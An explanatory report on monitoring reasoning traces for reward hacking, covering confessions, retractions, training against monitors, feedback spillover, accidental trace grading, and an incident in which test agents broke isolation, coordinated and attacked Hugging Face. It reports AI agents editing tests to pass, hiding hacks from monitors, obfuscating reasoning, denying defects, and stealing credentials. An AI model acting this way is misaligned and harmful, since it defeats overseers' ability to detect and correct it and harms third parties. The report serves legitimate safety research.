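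Before reinforcement learning, Llama was tested on a kind of hint that wasn't in the edited traces. It admitted the hint's influence in 43% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and wrongly claimed an influence in only 3% of the cases where the hint had made no difference. An admission was therefore about 14 times as likely when it was true as when it was false, which suggests that Llama had copied the phrase but had also learned something about when it applied.

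Near the end of reinforcement learning, the model admitted to being influenced by hints almost every time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on influenced and uninfluenced answers, fell from a peak of 77% to 57%, where 50% is chance. If it was admitting 94% of real influences by then, that means it also claimed an influence in about 80% of the cases where there was none. It would then be only 1.2 times as likely to admit an influence when there was one as when there wasn't. This estimate is rough because hardly any uninfluenced answers were left to measure. The admissions were still nearly always correct, mainly because the model was hacking on almost every answer.

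Turpin and colleagues suggest that admissions became so common, even though the reward ignored them, because reasoning about the hint in the trace made the hack easier for the model to learn. Once the model had written that a hint pointed to C, C was the natural answer, and it earned the reward. GRPO, their training algorithm, would have reinforced the admission along with the answer. The admissions also became less informative, shrinking to sentences such as "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C."

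Whether an admission is a report doesn't matter if a monitor only has to catch hacks in this environment, but it does matter if hacks become rare. If 1 run in 100 is a hack, an admission with the earlier ratio of 14 raises the chance of a hack to about 13%, which is enough to justify a closer look. With a ratio of 1.2, the chance stays close to 1%, and nearly every alarm is false. The lack of an admission doesn't show that a run is free of hacking either. The fully trained model followed the hint in almost all its answers to hinted questions, so the 6% without an admission were hacks too.

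OpenAI has tried making the reward depend on whether an admission is true. In *How confessions can keep language models honest*, the model produces a confession in addition to its main answer, and a judge scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting to a hack raises the reward for the confession and doesn't lower the reward for the answer. In one test, the model had to write sentences with specified word counts. It learned to fool a weak judge by adding a number such as "(12)" to a sentence with a different word count. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. OpenAI believes this is because confessing is easy, and because even a weak judge can verify a violation once the model has pointed it out. The confessions were also highly accurate when the model had followed the instructions, so it wasn't just confessing to everything.

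The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports that the model broke a rule and then hid it 4.4% of the time across OpenAI's stress tests. If 4.4% is a share of all runs, the model must have hidden a larger share of its violations. Still, there is more reason to treat these admissions as reports than Llama's, because training gave the model an incentive to make them accurate. This was possible because each confession was about something that had already happened, which a judge could check.

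### Why a retraction is harder to confirm

A retraction is harder to confirm than an admission because it is about what the agent won't do. If a coding agent writes "I will edit the tests", the monitor can confirm the admission by watching the next few commands for the edit. But if the agent writes "that would be cheating, I will fix the function", the monitor can't confirm the retraction from any single command, because the agent could still edit the tests at any point before the task ends.

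This makes a retraction less reliable the more work remains. Suppose that after a retraction the agent has a small chance h of editing the tests at each command, and that n commands remain. The chance that it keeps to its word is

P(kept) = (1 − h)^n

If the agent has a 0.5% chance of breaking a retraction at each command (h = 0.5%), it keeps 90% of its retractions when 20 commands remain, but only 61% when 100 remain. The retractions are worded the same in both cases.

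In practice, h probably rises when the honest approach isn't working. In one run that Baker and colleagues published, the agent repeatedly failed to write a correct solution. Then it wrote "Let's hack" and made the program return the error codes that the tests expected. An agent that renounces cheating before an easy repair may never face this situation, so a good record on easy tasks is weak evidence of how it will behave on hard ones.

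Believing a false retraction is also the costlier mistake, because a false admission only wastes the time of whoever inspects the run.

There is an argument for trusting both kinds of sentence. Baker and colleagues point out that an agent which has just written that it will try to skip some tests is likely to go on to do so, because in ordinary text the hack is the more natural continuation:

P(hack | trace) > P(genuine fix | trace)

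By the same reasoning, a genuine fix is the natural continuation of "that would be cheating". But if the score counts only passing tests, training rewards the hack whenever it works, and the fix only when the agent repairs the function. Language and reward both favour the hack after an admission, but after a retraction, language favours the fix while reward favours the hack on any task the agent finds hard.

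An agent can object to a hack in its trace and still carry it out. In another published run, the agent wrote that the task was hard and that quitting early was "unnatural but tests might pass". It quit early, passed all the tests and received a high reward. The agent never wrote that it would do something else, so this wasn't a full retraction, but a monitor looking for signs of conscience would have found one in the word "unnatural".

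### The retraction kept, the retraction broken and the silent hack

The coding agent might write its retraction, repair the function and leave the tests alone. It might write the same retraction, fail twice to repair the function, and then edit the tests. Or it might edit the tests without ever mentioning the idea in its trace, which discusses only the bug.

| Run | What the trace shows | What happens to the tests | Result with the original tests restored |
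|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction kept | Considers the hack, renounces it | Unchanged | Passes |
| Retraction broken | Considers the hack, renounces it, may mention it again | Edited | Fails |
| Silent hack | Discusses only the bug | Edited | Fails |

The first two runs can be identical up to the end of the retraction, so no monitor that has read only that far can tell them apart. If the agent then goes back on its retraction and writes about the edit, the trace will contain an admission, which a monitor like GPT-4o would have a good chance of catching. If the agent makes the edit without writing about it, the retraction will have misled any monitor that reads only the trace.

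A monitor that also reads the agent's actions can see the edit in both dishonest runs. Restoring the original tests and rerunning them, as Baker and colleagues did to label cheating, classifies all three runs correctly without anyone having to interpret what the model wrote. However, this check catches only hacks that change the tests. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could also hard-code the expected results in the program, and the original tests would still pass.

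None of the studies discussed here measures how often agents that renounce reward hacking then refrain from it, but the second experiment by Baker and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. GPT-4o caught almost all the cheating from the trace alone, so few cheating runs at that stage can have had traces that looked innocent throughout. It was therefore probably rare for an agent to renounce a hack and then cheat without later admitting it, unless GPT-4o was flagging the retractions themselves because they mentioned a hack. The experiment also does not show how many agents renounced the hack and then behaved honestly.

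The same setup could supply the missing number, which is how often agents cheat in runs that contain a retraction. Researchers would mark every retraction in the traces, use the restored tests to find which of those runs involved cheating, and compare that rate with the rate for runs on the same tasks without a retraction. They would have to group the tasks by difficulty, since an agent has more reason to cheat despite a retraction when the repair is hard.

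### Looking for an early commitment

A monitor can also look at when the model settles on an answer, rather than at what it writes about hacking. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a model working through a problem step by step should become confident gradually. A model that has taken its answer from a hint or a loophole may be confident from the start and may use the rest of the trace to justify that answer.

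They divide the trace into steps and apply forced answering after each one. They don't need to know the right answer, or even read the one the model would give. They look only at how concentrated the probabilities are for the answer's first token:

C = Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the probability of token i, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. C is 0 when the model is certain and becomes more negative as the probability spreads out. If four tokens are equally likely, C is −1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, C is −0.17. The researchers plot C over the trace and measure the area under the curve. A large area means the model was confident early, and the method flags traces whose area is above a threshold.

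Zhang and colleagues tested this on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using mathematics problems and questions about the behaviour of short programs. Some prompts claimed that a Stanford professor had given the answer. In other cases, the researchers used reinforcement learning to teach the model a less obvious shortcut. For example, the question's index number might be the answer, or the scoring program might accept any number divisible by 5. A response counted as taking a shortcut if its answer passed only because of the hint or the scoring flaw.

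On mathematics, the early-commitment method had F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.95, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for a GPT-4o monitor that read the traces. The F1 score combines the share of shortcuts a monitor catches with the share of its flags that are right. On code, the method scored 0.63 to 0.80, compared with 0.22 to 0.63 for GPT-4o.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o because it only had a prompt, while the researchers chose the threshold for their own method by maximising F1 on a separate set of examples. F1 also depends on how common shortcuts are. If half of the responses were shortcuts, a monitor that flagged every response would score 0.67, higher than any of GPT-4o's results. So these figures mainly show how little GPT-4o could learn from the traces of models that had taken a shortcut without mentioning it.

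Asking the models how confident they were was no substitute. The researchers tried two ways of asking, and in 8 of 12 comparisons the result was worse than chance, because the models tended to report lower confidence when they were taking a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the models hiding their confidence. The lower confidence could also correctly reflect that the written reasoning didn't support the answer.

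Early confidence can also have innocent causes. DeepSeek-R1, for example, seemed to have its answers to recall questions from the start. Zhang and colleagues used only challenging problems in their math tests, where early confidence is more suspicious. On a mix of easy and hard tasks, the method would probably raise many false alarms unless it accounted for difficulty. It also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which a company using someone else's model may not have.

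The method is also harder to apply to the coding agent, which produces a long series of commands instead of a short answer. The method already did worse on code questions, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the longer answers to those questions. The timing of a commitment is also an unreliable sign of cheating. An agent that plans from the beginning to edit the tests might show an early commitment, but one that tries an honest repair, fails and then cheats commits late, just as an honest agent does. A broken retraction is likely to follow the second pattern.

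A developer who already runs copies of the agent to estimate the chance of an edit could do so both before and after the retraction. If the estimate stayed high after the agent wrote "that would be cheating", the developer would have a reason to distrust that sentence before the agent acted. If the estimate fell, the developer would still need to repeat it after each failed repair. Zhang and colleagues did not test agents, so it isn't known whether such estimates would be accurate enough to use.

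## How can training separate talk of revision from behaviour?

A measurement of how often a coding agent sticks to its retractions applies only to the version tested. Further training can change that rate without changing how the retractions read. In the extreme case, called decoupling, the visible revisions in a reasoning trace no longer predict what the model does. Developers can cause this unintentionally, even if they never reward the trace directly, because reinforcement learning also applies the output's reward to the trace.

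### How a reward on the output reaches the trace

Call the task x, the trace c and the output y. For the coding agent, y includes the commands it runs. The model writes the trace first and the output after it, so the probability of producing both is π(c | x) · π(y | x, c). Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average reward, J = E[R(x, y)], where R depends only on the task and the output. The logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum, so the direction of the adjustment has two parts:

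∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ( ∇ log π(c | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, c) ) ]

The term with π(c | x) changes how likely the trace is, and the term with π(y | x, c) changes how likely the output is after that trace. The same reward R multiplies both, even though R does not depend on the trace. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give the version used in GRPO-style training, where each run's advantage replaces R.

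A single trace can lead to many outputs. Averaged over these, the pressure on the trace depends on

V(c) = E[ R(x, y) | x, c ],

compared with the average for other traces on the same task. A trace becomes more common if the outputs that tend to follow it earn more than average. Nothing in the formula checks whether the trace and the output agree. If the agent writes "that would be cheating", edits the tests anyway and earns a high reward, the update makes both the sentence and the edit more likely.

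If the reward depends only on passing tests, a hack earns the same whether the model first disavows it or openly admits it, so training doesn't favour disavowing a hack and then doing it anyway. Training begins to favour this once part of the reward depends on how the model words its reasoning.

### A toy case

Suppose the coding agent's honest attempts fix the function 60% of the time, earning 0.6 on average, while editing the tests always earns 1. (All the numbers here are invented.) The developer then adds a monitor that reads the trace and subtracts 0.5 when it finds an admission. The monitor subtracts nothing if the trace also contains a retraction, so a hack that follows a retraction still earns 1. The last column shows the rewards if the developer instead checks the test files and subtracts 0.5 for any edit.

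| Kind of run | No penalty | Penalty on the admission | Penalty on the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hack with an admission | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hack after a retraction | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With the penalty on the admission, the broken retraction earns the most. How fast it takes over depends on how common it is at the start. Say that 60% of runs are honest, 39% are hacks with an admission and 1% are hacks after a retraction. One honest run in ten also contains a retraction, which the agent keeps. Under a simple growth rule, each kind of run grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average:

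| Training time (arbitrary units) | Honest | Hack with an admission | Hack after a retraction | Share of retractions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 86% |
| 5 | 66% | 26% | 8% | 45% |
| 10 | 47% | 11% | 42% | 10% |
| 15 | 13% | 2% | 85% | 1% |

The penalty seems to work at first, with honest runs becoming more common and hacking falling from 40% to 34% of runs by time 5. But by then the agent already breaks more than half of its retractions, and soon afterwards hacking takes over. The monitor's alarms keep getting rarer throughout, so the developer can't use them to tell when the improvement ended.

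With the penalty on the edit, honest attempts earn the most and make up 92% of runs by time 20. With a weaker penalty of 0.3, hacks would earn 0.7, more than honest attempts, and would take over. Even then, admissions would outnumber broken retractions by 39 to 1 among the hacks, so a monitor could catch nearly all the hacks. Even a small penalty on the admission, by contrast, favours hacks without one.

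The toy case makes decoupling look more certain than it is. It assumes that the agent sometimes retracts a plan to hack but hacks anyway before training adds the penalty, and training can't reinforce something that never happens. It also treats the three kinds of run as separate, while in a real network they share parameters. Training the agent not to write about a hack could therefore also make it less likely to hack, especially if it needs the text to plan.

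### What happened when OpenAI trained against a monitor

Baker and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on the coding tasks in which the agent could edit the tests. They rewarded a run only if it passed the tests and GPT-4o, which read only the trace, did not flag it. They then compared this agent with one rewarded only for passing the tests.

The agent under pressure wrote more honest solutions than the other agent throughout training and hacked less overall. But it still hacked at a significant rate, and GPT-4o eventually caught almost none of its cheating, though it caught nearly all of the other agent's.

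In one published example of revision talk, the agent considers a few ways to fix the problem in its trace and mentions wanting to double-check certain things. It then changes a unit test so that the test passes trivially. The researchers present this trace as typical, but they didn't count double-checks or retractions, so it is unclear whether training made such phrases more common or only removed the incriminating sentences and left these phrases behind.

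Light optimization against the monitor brought a real gain early in training. Baker and colleagues compared the agent trained this way with a filtered agent, which was the ordinary agent retrying up to 32 times until the same monitor accepted a solution. At first, the agent trained against the monitor produced more honest solutions and hacked no more often than the filtered agent. About a quarter of the way through training, its rate of hacking climbed quickly, while the filtered agent's stayed low. By the middle of training, the filtered agent often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts. This is a drawback, but it would at least warn a developer that something was wrong.

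A developer who could see the true hacking rate might stop a quarter of the way through and keep the benefit. Baker and colleagues could measure that rate with the restored tests, but most tasks have no such check. They therefore recommend not putting strong pressure on traces and accepting what they call a monitorability tax, such as slightly weaker models or more expensive inference.

They also describe a much weaker pressure in OpenAI's own practice. When the monitor flagged a hack, engineers fixed the bug that had allowed it, but bugs behind unflagged hacks stayed in place, so training could gradually reinforce hacks that the agent didn't write about. The researchers had not found evidence of this effect.

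### When the text and the computation conflict

Not every reward on a trace leads to this result. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to predict which ones will, by asking what each part of the reward acts on. A reward on the trace acts on its text. A reward on the output acts on the computation that the model does while writing the trace, because that computation has to produce a good output. There are then three possibilities:

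- The rewards are in conflict if the text that earns the trace reward can't describe the computation that earns the output reward. Penalising talk of cheating while rewarding a hack is an example.
- They are orthogonal if some text can do both. A model rewarded for writing in capital letters can still write, in capitals, that it is going to hack the tests.
- They are aligned if writing well-rewarded text also improves the computation, as when a reward for sound mathematical steps leads to more correct answers.

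The researchers tested these predictions on two tasks, inserting a backdoor in code and tracking a series of coin flips. Monitorability fell when the rewards conflicted and stayed high otherwise. In the coin task, a length penalty led the model to use abbreviations that no longer clearly showed what it was tracking. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimize, which may explain why some earlier experiments that put pressure on traces found no obfuscation.

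The classification can change from task to task even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose a developer rewards traces that renounce cheating, and separately rewards passing tests. On a task the agent can solve, it can write "I will fix the function", do so, and earn both rewards. On a task where it can pass only by editing the tests, it can earn both rewards only by writing that sentence and then editing the tests anyway. Training on a mixture of these tasks could therefore teach the agent to write the retraction every time but act on it only when the repair is easy. The experiments didn't test retractions, so this is an inference from the framework.

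### Feedback spillover

A common proposal is to reward and penalise only outputs, which Korbak and colleagues argue should leave traces free to reveal bad intentions. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, show that a penalty applied only to the output can still remove information from the trace, an effect they call feedback spillover.

The same parameters produce both the trace and the output, so a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may also make its traces look safe. Drori and colleagues call this parametric spillover. Conditional spillover happens because the model writes the trace before the output. A safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces the trace when the output avoids the penalty.

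Each route corresponds to one part of the policy gradient. If the reward is a task score R_task minus an output penalty P, the update for a run is

(R_task − P) ∇ log π(c | x) + (R_task − P) ∇ log π(y | x, c).

The penalty in the trace term causes conditional spillover. The researchers' remedy, reward targeting, removes it from there and keeps it in the output term:

R_task ∇ log π(c | x) + (R_task − P) ∇ log π(y | x, c).

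Even with reward targeting, the output term still changes parameters that the trace depends on. To prevent this, a second remedy called "mind and face" uses one model to write the trace and another to write the output. In theory, neither remedy is enough alone. If a developer used two models without reward targeting, training would still reward the trace-writing model for traces that lead to safe-looking outputs.

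Drori and colleagues tested both remedies in three settings, averaging each result over ten training runs:

| Setting | What the output penalty targets | What happened to the trace | Both remedies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B submits an answer that it can reliably find only by reading the checking program | Mentioning the checking program | It mentioned reading the program less often, though the model nearly always submitted the right answer | No spillover, high reward |
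| Qwen-14B factors the derivative of a polynomial | Writing out the expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared | Most of it returned, with the same reward |
| Qwen3-4B answers questions whose correct answer appears only in a hint | Mentioning the hint | It mentioned the hint much less often, though the model still used it | The hint reappeared, but the reward fell almost to zero |

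In the first and third settings, the model had to use the information it no longer mentioned, so its traces revealed less about the same behaviour. In the polynomial setting, however, the penalised behaviour is writing the expanded derivative, so a model that stops writing it has stopped the behaviour itself. The researchers acknowledge that this setting shows a change of reasoning and not concealment. In the third setting, either remedy alone kept the hint visible but lowered the reward somewhat, while combining them nearly prevented the model from learning the task.

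The group had reported its first example in a forum post, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (2025), by lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues. In a comment there, Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the hack probably needed little or no reasoning and that a model trained on a single task could learn tricks specific to it. The later settings partly answer the objection about a single task, but the one about easy hacks still stands. Drori and colleagues say their results don't contradict earlier findings that traces stay informative when the model needs them. That offers little reassurance about retractions, because editing a test file is also easy.

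None of these experiments counted retractions, but spillover could produce them. Suppose a judge reads the coding agent's final message to the user and penalises any sign of cheating. A message describing a clean repair follows naturally from "that would be cheating, I will fix the function". Training would then reinforce the retraction along with the clean message, whatever the agent did to the tests in between. A penalty based on restoring the original tests and running them would not reward the retraction this way, because wording can't change the test results.

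### Rewards that contradict the task

Yan and Hewitt removed even the penalty on the output's appearance and trained three open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, on rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour. On one task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward went to responses that exceeded it. On another, the model compared two responses that people had rated equally and was rewarded for choosing the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude. On a coding task, the reward went to programs that passed some but not all of the tests. For each task, they also trained a control model from the same starting point on the correct reward.

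The models learned the rewarded behaviour, with hack rates of 59% to 100%, compared with at most 15% for the controls. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. On the word-limit task, the models mostly wrote in their traces about staying within the limit, but their responses could be three times as long as it allowed.

This is close to a direct measurement of decoupling, although it concerns a stated aim and not a revision. Training didn't have to teach the model to hide anything. The model kept discussing the prompt in its traces while its outputs moved towards what earned reward. In the policy gradient, the output term can change what the model does after writing "I must stay under the limit" without the trace term changing that sentence. A coding agent's retractions could lose their meaning in the same way, if they began as a sincere habit from earlier training and the behaviour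 that used to follow them then changed.

The traces were still partly connected to the outputs. Yan and Hewitt gave the untrained model traces from the word-limit task and let it write the response. The model exceeded the limit about as often after a trace that only listed many topics to cover as after one that stated the real reward. So a trace can lead to the hack even when it states the opposite aim. The stronger of two monitors caught more of these long lists than the weaker one, though.

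On the coding task, results varied between repeated runs because some models' traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code". When the traces still contained a draft of the program, the monitor could often find the bugs in it.

Most real mistakes in rewards are less perverse than these. For example, a developer with incomplete tests would reward programs that pass them all, and many of those programs would be correct. But low monitorability doesn't seem to require a direct contradiction between prompt and reward. When Yan and Hewitt took the word limit out of the prompt but kept rewarding long responses, average monitorability stayed about as low as before.

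To fix this, the researchers first have a language model compare high-scoring and low-scoring outputs from an initial training run and propose descriptions of what the reward favours. They keep the description that most improves the untrained model's score when added to the prompt. They then train again from the start, giving the model the description in half of the runs, and teach it to produce the resulting traces without the description. After this training, the monitor flagged 85% of hacks, and some traces contained sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution".

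The average hack rate fell only from 87% to 79%, so the method mainly made hacks visible. It also caused false alarms on the comparison task, where the monitor flagged traces from models that had learned the correct reward. For the coding agent, the method would replace a misleading retraction with an admission, which the developer had in effect taught the agent to write. The admission is useful as long as it is accurate, but it doesn't make retractions more reliable.

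### When graders saw the traces by accident

A company can let a model's traces affect its reward by mistake, even after deciding not to. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders, the language models that score outputs during training, had been able to read the traces in part of the training of several recent models. An automatic detection system had found the problem in past runs.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw an early draft of the disclosure and published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. According to the review, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Instant was also affected. OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects, mainly because access to the traces had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores and the models' monitorability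 scores stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agrees. It writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It still worries about rare passages. If the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader lowered the score only in those, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while every average stayed the same. OpenAI staff told Redwood Research they considered this unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons.

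This example would involve 0.1% of 1.5% of the runs, or 15 in a million. The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake. It then argues that the training was so large that even that fraction of it might exceed the reinforcement learning in almost any study of how quickly traces lose information. The corrected figure weakens that argument, but outsiders can't check it either way because OpenAI treats the scale of its training as commercially sensitive.

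OpenAI tested how much grading it takes to change a trace. All but one of its experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the amounts of training it tried were not enough to change the properties it studied. One of those properties was how confident the traces sounded, so this is one of the few results that bear on the language of doubt. Redwood Research considers the evidence compelling for such properties but notes that others may change at different speeds. The result may therefore not apply to a retraction that appears in one run in a thousand, which is more like the rare mention of a goal than a general tone of confidence.

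Anthropic's exposure was larger. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error gave the reward function access to reasoning traces in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed traces in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes, near the end of its training. Claude Opus 4's traces had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

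The post suggests that reading 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain a trace, the chance that none of 100 random inputs contains one is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. The earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it. Anthropic does not rely heavily on traces in its safety case for these models, which may partly explain why it gave the problem less attention.

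Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses in the post that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he doesn't think these accidents are the main cause. He suspects the models don't clearly separate their thinking from their output, so training on outputs carries over to traces. This would be parametric spillover on a large scale. Retractions of easy hacks depend on models' propensity to write out their reasoning, which he expects such pressure to affect more than the necessity of doing so.

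### Ordinary reinforcement learning can also help

Most reinforcement learning doesn't involve a trace monitor or a deliberately wrong reward. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that training without them, at current frontier scales, "does not appear to meaningfully degrade monitorability". This finding is an average over many evaluations of two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1. On some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, their traces became shorter during training and monitorability fell. Those are the tasks most like editing a test file. The evaluations did not measure whether models stick to their retractions.

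Smaller experiments have found improvements in monitorability. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on different kinds of problem, rewarding only correct answers and format. They measured monitorability with g-mean², mostly in hint experiments. The table shows the average change in this score across the two models and several test areas.

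| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early column probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat, because it shows the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps, and random variation alone would make the best of several checkpoints look like an improvement. The differences between datasets are more informative. Training on instructions, such as requirements about the form of a response, helped most consistently. Adding 600 steps of this training after general training raised the peak score from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller model. Science training made Qwen3-4B's traces considerably less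 monitorable on code and on a test of deliberate underperformance.

Better task performance does not fully explain these gains. Capability rose in most runs, but its correlation with monitorability was weak and sometimes negative. Training on very hard problems produced almost no gain in monitorability compared with medium ones.

Xiong and colleagues link the gains in monitorability to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, not to a stronger dependence of the answer on the trace. Higher monitorability often went with less attention from the answer to the trace. A model that attends more closely to the prompt is more likely to mention a hint it found there. Similarly, a coding agent might pay more attention to an instruction not to edit the tests, and behave better. But its behaviour would then depend more on the instruction, and not necessarily on the retraction it had written.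 If the prompt didn't mention the tests, the agent might still retract a plan to edit them and then edit them anyway.

The findings of Xiong and colleagues and of Yan and Hewitt are compatible, since one group rewarded correct answers and the other rewarded violations of the task. When the honest method earns the most reward, a model does best by working through the problem in its trace and following that trace in its output. But a developer may not know which kind of reward a given environment provides.

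### Training the trace and the output to stay together

Another approach is to reward the connection directly. In the paper that introduced their information-theoretic account of monitoring, Anwar and colleagues propose a reward for traces that make their own outputs more predictable. Training already samples a group of n runs for each task, so it can compare how likely output y_i is after its own trace with how likely it is after the other traces in the group:

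r_i = log π(y_i | x, c_i) − log [ (1/n) Σ_k π(y_i | x, c_k) ]

The reward is the log of the output's probability after its own trace divided by its average probability across all the traces. This is then divided by the output's length so that longer outputs don't get larger rewards. Suppose the coding agent's edit to the tests has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.3, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the edit has a probability of 0.3 after every trace, the reward is zero, because the trace gave no information about the edit. Computing the reward doesn't require a monitor or anyone to label the edit as a hack.

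The reward doesn't depend on what the trace means. A trace that reads "that would be cheating, I will fix the function" still earns 1.1 if it makes the edit that likely. Training could therefore, in principle, turn retractions into a dependable sign of cheating. A monitor that had measured this relationship could use it to detect cheating, but anyone who took the retraction at face value would be badly misled.

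Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a constraint partly for this reason. It penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, relative to the start of this training stage, so the model can't give old sentences new meanings without being penalised. The reward for predictability changes only the trace, while the constraint acts only on the output. They also cap the reward for traces that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the others.

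The constraint discourages any change to the existing link between traces and behaviour, even if the starting model usually edits the tests after a retraction. The model can still improve by writing different traces that it already tends to follow with honest work.

That is mostly what happened in the coding experiment. It started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had been trained against a monitor and had learned to pass the visible tests without solving the problem in general. A program counted as a hack if it passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one.

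| Model | Hacks | Honest passes | Hacks that the monitor caught | Honest runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for predictability only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward and constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Without the constraint, hacking fell furthest, but the model neither hacked nor passed honestly in more than two thirds of runs. With the constraint, uncaught hacks fell from about 85% of all runs to about 17%. The researchers swapped traces and outputs between the two models and found that most of the rise in honest passes came from the new traces, which would have led the original model to write correct code too.

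The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks, so a clean trace from the retrained model would be only moderately reassuring. Results were better in a customer-service setting, where the starting model had read documents about monitors and learned to deny product defects while obscuring its reasons. After the new training, denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations, and the share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

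Anwar and colleagues also tested whether traces had more influence on the final answer, which is closer to what the intention reading requires. For a model with traces shortened by earlier training, the share of science traces with at least one clearly influential passage rose from 37.4% to 41.9%. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the true change may be close to zero.

Researchers had deliberately caused the loss of monitorability in every model in the recovery experiments. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the method would repair a loss that arose naturally in a stronger agent, and whether the repair would survive further training. For the coding experiment, they report only what the monitor caught, though they could also have measured how often a retraction came before a hack, since the hidden test shows which runs were honest.

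## What do revisions tell an overseer about an agent that acts?

An agent with tools works in a loop. It writes some reasoning, runs a command, reads the result and reasons again. After t rounds, its next decision depends on the whole history

h_t = (task, c_1, a_1, o_1, …, c_t, a_t, o_t),

where c is a stretch of the trace, a is an action and o is what the environment returns. If F is the set of actions the agent has renounced, a retraction at step k is a prediction about every later step: a_t ∉ F for all t > k.

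An overseer, meaning a person or system that can stop the agent, can check a retraction against the agent's next command, which a reader of a mathematics trace can't do. That command can show that the retraction failed, but no single command can confirm that it succeeded.

An agent can return to a plan it has rejected because its history keeps changing. Error messages, web pages and messages from other agents enter the history, and any of them can give the agent a new reason to carry out the plan. If the software deletes or condenses the part containing the retraction, the history may also no longer give the agent a reason to avoid the plan.

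Some actions also do harm before anyone can check them. Checking afterwards works well enough for a test file, which the developer can restore, but it is much less useful once the agent has sent an email or deleted a server.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case began with ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running in July 2026. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The instructions ruled out other routes. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of them have never been solved by any model.

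OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Agents that were stuck found a way to exchange messages through an internal software repository, and about 1,200 eventually did so. Between July 11 and 13, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on its servers and took credentials and private data. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running with reduced safeguards.

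METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of what the agents wrote. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its raw trace. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked selected passages themselves.

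### How the investigators inferred motive

Sol labelled the reasons in the traces of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining, allowing several reasons per agent. Sol found interest in the scorer, the program that would decide whether the agent had passed, in 97 traces, mentions of solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, and mentions of helping other agents in 21. When Sol picked one main motive per agent, it was learning about the scorer for about 60% of them and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully and considers these two motives hard to separate.

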